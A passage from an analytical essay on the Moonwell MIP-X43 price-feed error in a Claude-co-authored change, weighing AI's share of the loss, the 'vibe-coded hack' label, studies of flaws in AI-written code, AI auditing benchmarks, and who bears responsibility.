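If the contributor had typed the same cbETH entry by hand, the tests would still have passed, bots would still have paid about a dollar per token, and the loss would have been the same. AI made a difference only if, without it, somebody would have chosen another price source, reviewers would have read the change more carefully, or the work would have gone more slowly.

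The choice of source is the most important of these. Someone matching each market with its feed by hand would have had to look up cbETH in Moonwell's address list, and a developer who knew the protocol might have remembered that cbETH needed two feeds. But a tired person could easily have picked the wrong entry, and that may be what happened.

Rekt suggests that a human developer who saw an output of $1.12 might have felt "a flicker of wrongness". That is plausible, but the pull request probably did not show the number, so even someone writing the entry by hand would have had to query the feed to see it. Reviewers who noticed the co-author line may have trusted the code more, as Ji and colleagues would predict, or checked it more closely.

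It is harder to judge whether the speed of working with AI contributed to the loss. Without AI, the contributor might have added wrappers to fewer markets at a time and given each one more attention, or might have made the same change a few weeks later with the same error.

Pashov's point that a senior developer could have made this mistake does not settle the matter, because AI might still make it more often. A rough way to express AI's share is:

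share of errors due to AI = (error rate with AI − error rate without AI) ÷ error rate with AI

The rates should count only errors that get past every check and take effect, so that they reflect the weaker review Collins describes. Suppose 2 in 1,000 changes written with AI put a wrong price into use, compared with 1 in 1,000 written without it. AI would then account for half of the errors in AI-assisted changes. If the rates were 1.2 and 1 in 1,000, its share would be a sixth. If they were equal, the formula would give zero.

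Under the first assumption, AI's expected share of the combined loss to borrowers and lenders, estimated earlier at about $3.7 million, would be about $1.85 million. This is an average over many similar cases, since in any single case AI either made the difference or did not. The formula can also understate AI's role. If AI prevents some errors that people would have made and causes others, the two rates can be equal even though AI caused many of the errors that remain.

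Edwards's rule might not have stopped MIP-X43. If reviewers had applied it only to the lines Claude wrote, and the contributor had typed the cbETH entry, they would have skipped the line with the error. If they had applied it to the whole pull request, they would have read more closely but might still have missed the error, because the only visible clue was the second "ETH" in a name. A better rule would require a price comparison for every change to a price source. That would have caught the error, and reviewers would not have needed to know how much of the code Claude wrote.

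### Whether it was the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity

Pashov raised the link to AI as a question in his post of 17 February, which ForkLog reproduces. The next day MEXC published a more confident version, reporting that people were describing the loss as "one of the first major exploits directly linked to AI-generated Solidity code".

"Solidity" is accurate, because the wrong entry was in a Solidity file. "Hack" is doubtful, since Moonwell set the wrong price itself.

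"Vibe-coded" could describe how the contributor wrote the code or the whole process behind its release. A developer can vibe-code a first draft that others later read and test, but the public record does not show whether the contributor did so. The whole process was not vibe coding, which ordinarily involves no human review, tests or audit. Human reviewers approved the change, Moonwell had tests, and it had commissioned an audit, though the audit may not have covered the file with the error.

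"First" is the weakest part of the label, because hardly anyone had been looking for earlier cases. In May 2025, Georgia Tech began tracing publicly reported flaws in ordinary software to AI tools. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, said nobody had tracked AI-linked flaws before. According to *The Security Cost of 'Vibe Coding'*, the project takes known flaws from public lists, uses Git's blame command to find the commit that introduced each one, and then has an AI model verify the result.

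By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had listed 78 flaws introduced by AI-generated code, out of 46,831 security advisories. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to tell which lines were at fault. Roughly 25 of the 78 flaws appeared before February, so AI had introduced security flaws into other software before the Moonwell loss. Smart contract losses rarely appear in such lists, so the project could easily have missed an earlier case in Solidity.

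The project also misses AI-written code that has no label. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said the count was a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to have been heavily vibe-coded. Most traces of AI were gone, and his team could confirm only about 20 cases, or roughly 1 in 15. If smart contract cases were detected at the same rate, about 14 would go unnoticed, on average, before one was caught. Zhao probably chose OpenClaw because it is extreme, so the true number of missed cases may be much lower.

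Missing labels are common elsewhere too. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 code repositories with records of developers' AI sessions. In 57.1% of these repositories, no commit lists an AI as an author. Some of the sessions may have produced no code, but many developers evidently use AI without recording it in their commits. It would be more defensible to describe the Moonwell case as the first widely reported loss from a smart contract change with an AI co-author.

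The OECD monitor classifies the case as an "AI Incident", its term for harm that has already happened, rather than a "hazard". AI generated the summary and the reasoning behind this label, and the site carries a warning not to report them as the OECD's official views. According to the reasoning, a human developer could have made the error, but the AI's involvement was still "a contributing factor". That standard requires only that AI was involved in the code, so the label is not independent evidence that Claude caused the loss.

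### How often AI-written code is flawed

MEXC supports its account with a study that found 69 vulnerabilities in 15 AI-built applications. The original is a report by Ori David that the security firm Tenzai published on 13 January 2026, according to the blog xhack-net. It shares the title *Bad Vibes* with Georgia Tech's article but is unrelated to it.

Tenzai gave five coding agents identical instructions to build three applications. xhack-net lists 16 vulnerabilities for Claude Code, 14 for Devin, and 13 each for Cursor, Codex and Replit. David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that he had set out to find the safest tool. With only three applications per tool, a difference of three flaws is too small to rank the tools.

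None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands through a form. The agents consistently used the standard protection against it, according to a conference abstract from AppSec Day Israel. They did worse where there was no standard protection and the instructions were incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that four of the five agents wrote code that accepted orders for a negative number of items, and three wrote code that allowed negative prices.

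This result is the closest to Moonwell's error, because using the wrong price source is also a mistake about what a number means. No standard protection exists against supplying a rate in ether where the contract expects dollars. The comparison is loose, though, because Moonwell's tests did reject negative prices, after an edit credited to Claude, and the model had far more existing code to follow. Tenzai also compared the agents only with each other, so its results don't show whether human programmers would have done better.

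The same problem affects SusVibes, a set of 200 programming tasks that VerSprite's *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* describes. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced working code for 61% of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 10.5%, so about 83% of its working solutions had a security flaw. However, the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the low score is not evidence that AI writes less secure code than people do.

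Results also vary widely with the method. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites two very different figures:

- Wessling found that 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better.
- Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files on GitHub that were labelled as AI-generated, and found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them.

Neither figure measures the chance that a particular AI-written change will cause a loss. A file can contain a weakness that nobody can exploit, and an automated scan can miss a serious error that looks like normal code, such as the cbETH entry.

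Other researchers use co-author lines to find AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) collected 6,699 repositories with AI-authored commits and checked which quality problems each commit introduced or fixed. *LLMVul* (2026) scanned about 321,000 commits and found 7,018 that named an AI tool, or about 2%. It treated co-author lines as the most reliable sign of AI authorship, because software adds them automatically.

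That reliability is limited for Moonwell because, under the rules in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, its commit would count as AI-authored even if the contributor had typed the cbETH entry. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI involvement in security fixes, more cautiously calls such commits "candidate" cases.

*Between the Commits* points out that studies of finished commits also leave out errors corrected before the code was committed. If developers using AI correct many mistakes at that stage, the model's own error rate is higher than the rate measured in commits. The formula above depends on the errors that remain after correction, but these studies do not count wrong price sources in smart contracts, with or without AI.

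Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech counted six known cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Part of the rise must come from wider use. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code accounts for over 40 of the flaws in the Georgia Tech list, but it is popular and adds a co-author line by default, which makes its work easier to trace.

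### Whether AI could have caught the error

AI can also look for flaws, and the evidence for this use is better. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test made from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each AI agent had an hour to find a flaw and profit from it on a private copy of the blockchain. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts.

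The models might have read about the older attacks in their training data, so the researchers also did a separate count of contracts attacked after that data ended. Three models exploited 19 of these contracts, with simulated thefts worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of that value. One was WebKeyDAO, which attackers had exploited in March 2025 because of misconfigured parameters. An AI agent could therefore sometimes find a configuration error by looking for a way to make money.

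The same approach would have suited MIP-X43. Moonwell could have run the proposal on a fork and asked an agent to make a profit there. With the faulty price, a deposit of $100 was enough to borrow about 71 cbETH, worth roughly 80 ether. SCONE-bench counts any gain of at least 0.1 ether as a success. A capable agent would probably have found this profit, because it only had to notice that one asset was almost free.

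*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* gives some reason for doubt. In March 2026, it tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model in the study. The Moonwell loss was excluded because it came four days before the last release. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at finding the flaws, succeeding in 13 of its 20 graded incidents (65%). But five agents made 110 attempts in total to exploit the flaws, and none made a profit. Many of those attacks required several contracts and complicated sequences of transactions, whereas over-borrowing cbETH took one deposit and one loan.

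The study behind the 65% figure included only flaws in program logic and did not penalise false alarms, so the figure is not the chance that Opus 4.6 would have spotted the cbETH entry in review. Every agent in the study missed four of the 22 flaws, mostly where the answer depended on how several contracts worked together. The cbETH error was of this type, because the feed, the wrapper and the lending contracts each worked correctly alone. Ohtamaa's experiment is also little guide to a normal review, because hints help a great deal. In the original EVMbench tests, detailed hints raised one model's success at exploiting flaws from under two-thirds to about 96%.

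AI can also build better tools for human auditors. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having agents write analysis software for a single system, the Miden virtual machine. The tools found real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. A similar tool for Moonwell could label every feed with its unit and reject any market whose final price was not in dollars. Chainlink already publishes the quote asset of its feeds, so much of the labelling could be automatic. Building this tool would take far less than six months, but somebody would first have to recognise units as a risk.

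The most ambitious recent work aims to rule out whole classes of flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Until recently, such proofs took experts years for a single program. Each proof covers every permitted input, not just those that somebody tests, and a separate program checks each of its steps. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

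These proofs would not have caught Moonwell's error. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on inputs under 64 megabytes. Moonwell's oracle did not crash when it returned 1.12, and the assertion that the price was above zero was true. A proof could have confirmed both facts for every positive rate while the oracle still priced cbETH at about a dollar.

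A proof of a different property could have helped. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, the written statement of what the program should do. Suppose the specification for cbETH had been:

reported price = cbETH/ETH rate × ETH/USD price

The faulty configuration would have failed this specification at once. But anyone who wrote the specification would already have known that cbETH needed two feeds, and could have checked the entry directly. AI could also write the specification, though it might repeat its own mistake there. A general rule that every market price must be in dollars would be safer, because it does not require knowing how cbETH works.

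The before-and-after price comparison is still the better way to catch this error. It costs almost nothing, gives the same answer every time and needs no AI. AI is more useful for finding errors that nobody has thought to write a test for.

### Who was responsible

No single percentage of the loss can be assigned to AI, because several failures were each necessary for it. The right price source would have prevented the loss, and so would a price comparison in the tests, a reviewer who noticed the second "ETH", a voter who questioned the new wrapper, or a limit on implausible prices in the live contracts. If avoiding any one failure would have prevented the whole loss, the failures' shares do not have to add up to 100%.

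Smart contracts were another cause. Schneier, a security expert, has long argued that "a human process is actually a security feature", and repeated the point two months before the loss in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), a post about SCONE-bench. A company that keeps its own records, such as Bithumb, can at least try to cancel mistaken credits. Moonwell had plenty of human process before MIP-X43 took effect, but afterwards the contracts completed each liquidation without human approval.

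Moral responsibility depends on what each party could have known and what its job was:

- **The contributor** submitted the change and was in the best position to check the source for cbETH. This holds whether the contributor or Claude chose it, since a person who delegates a task still has to check the result. Pashov likewise accepted that final responsibility lies with the human, according to Rekt. But people make slips, and review exists to catch them.
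- **The reviewers** had the job of finding errors and missed one. The clue was small, and they apparently had no tool that would have shown them the price.
- **Halborn** bears some responsibility if its audit included the configuration file, and little if Moonwell never asked it to look there.
- **The voters** had the power to reject MIP-X43, but most of them could not realistically have checked the addresses.
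- **Anthropic** had no part in Moonwell's process. It did advertise Opus 4.6 as better at catching its own mistakes, and it would deserve criticism if the model did much worse than that claim led customers to expect. One error of uncertain authorship does not show this.

The strongest case is against Moonwell as an organisation. It had lost $5.4 million to wrong prices in the previous four months, and in November its own auditor had publicly pointed out the lack of guardrails. An individual overlooking one entry in a long list is easier to excuse than an organisation changing the price sources for many markets at once, after two such losses, without comparing the prices before and after.

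Legal responsibility differs from moral fault, because a contract can exclude liability for a party that is at fault, and a party can owe money without having done anything wrong. Here it would depend on Moonwell's agreements with its developers and auditor, Anthropic's terms for its customers, and the law of whichever country's courts heard the case. Rekt and MEXC mention no lawsuit. The recovery plan drew on the MFAM treasury and Moonwell's future revenue, so token holders bore the cost of compensation regardless of who had made the mistake.
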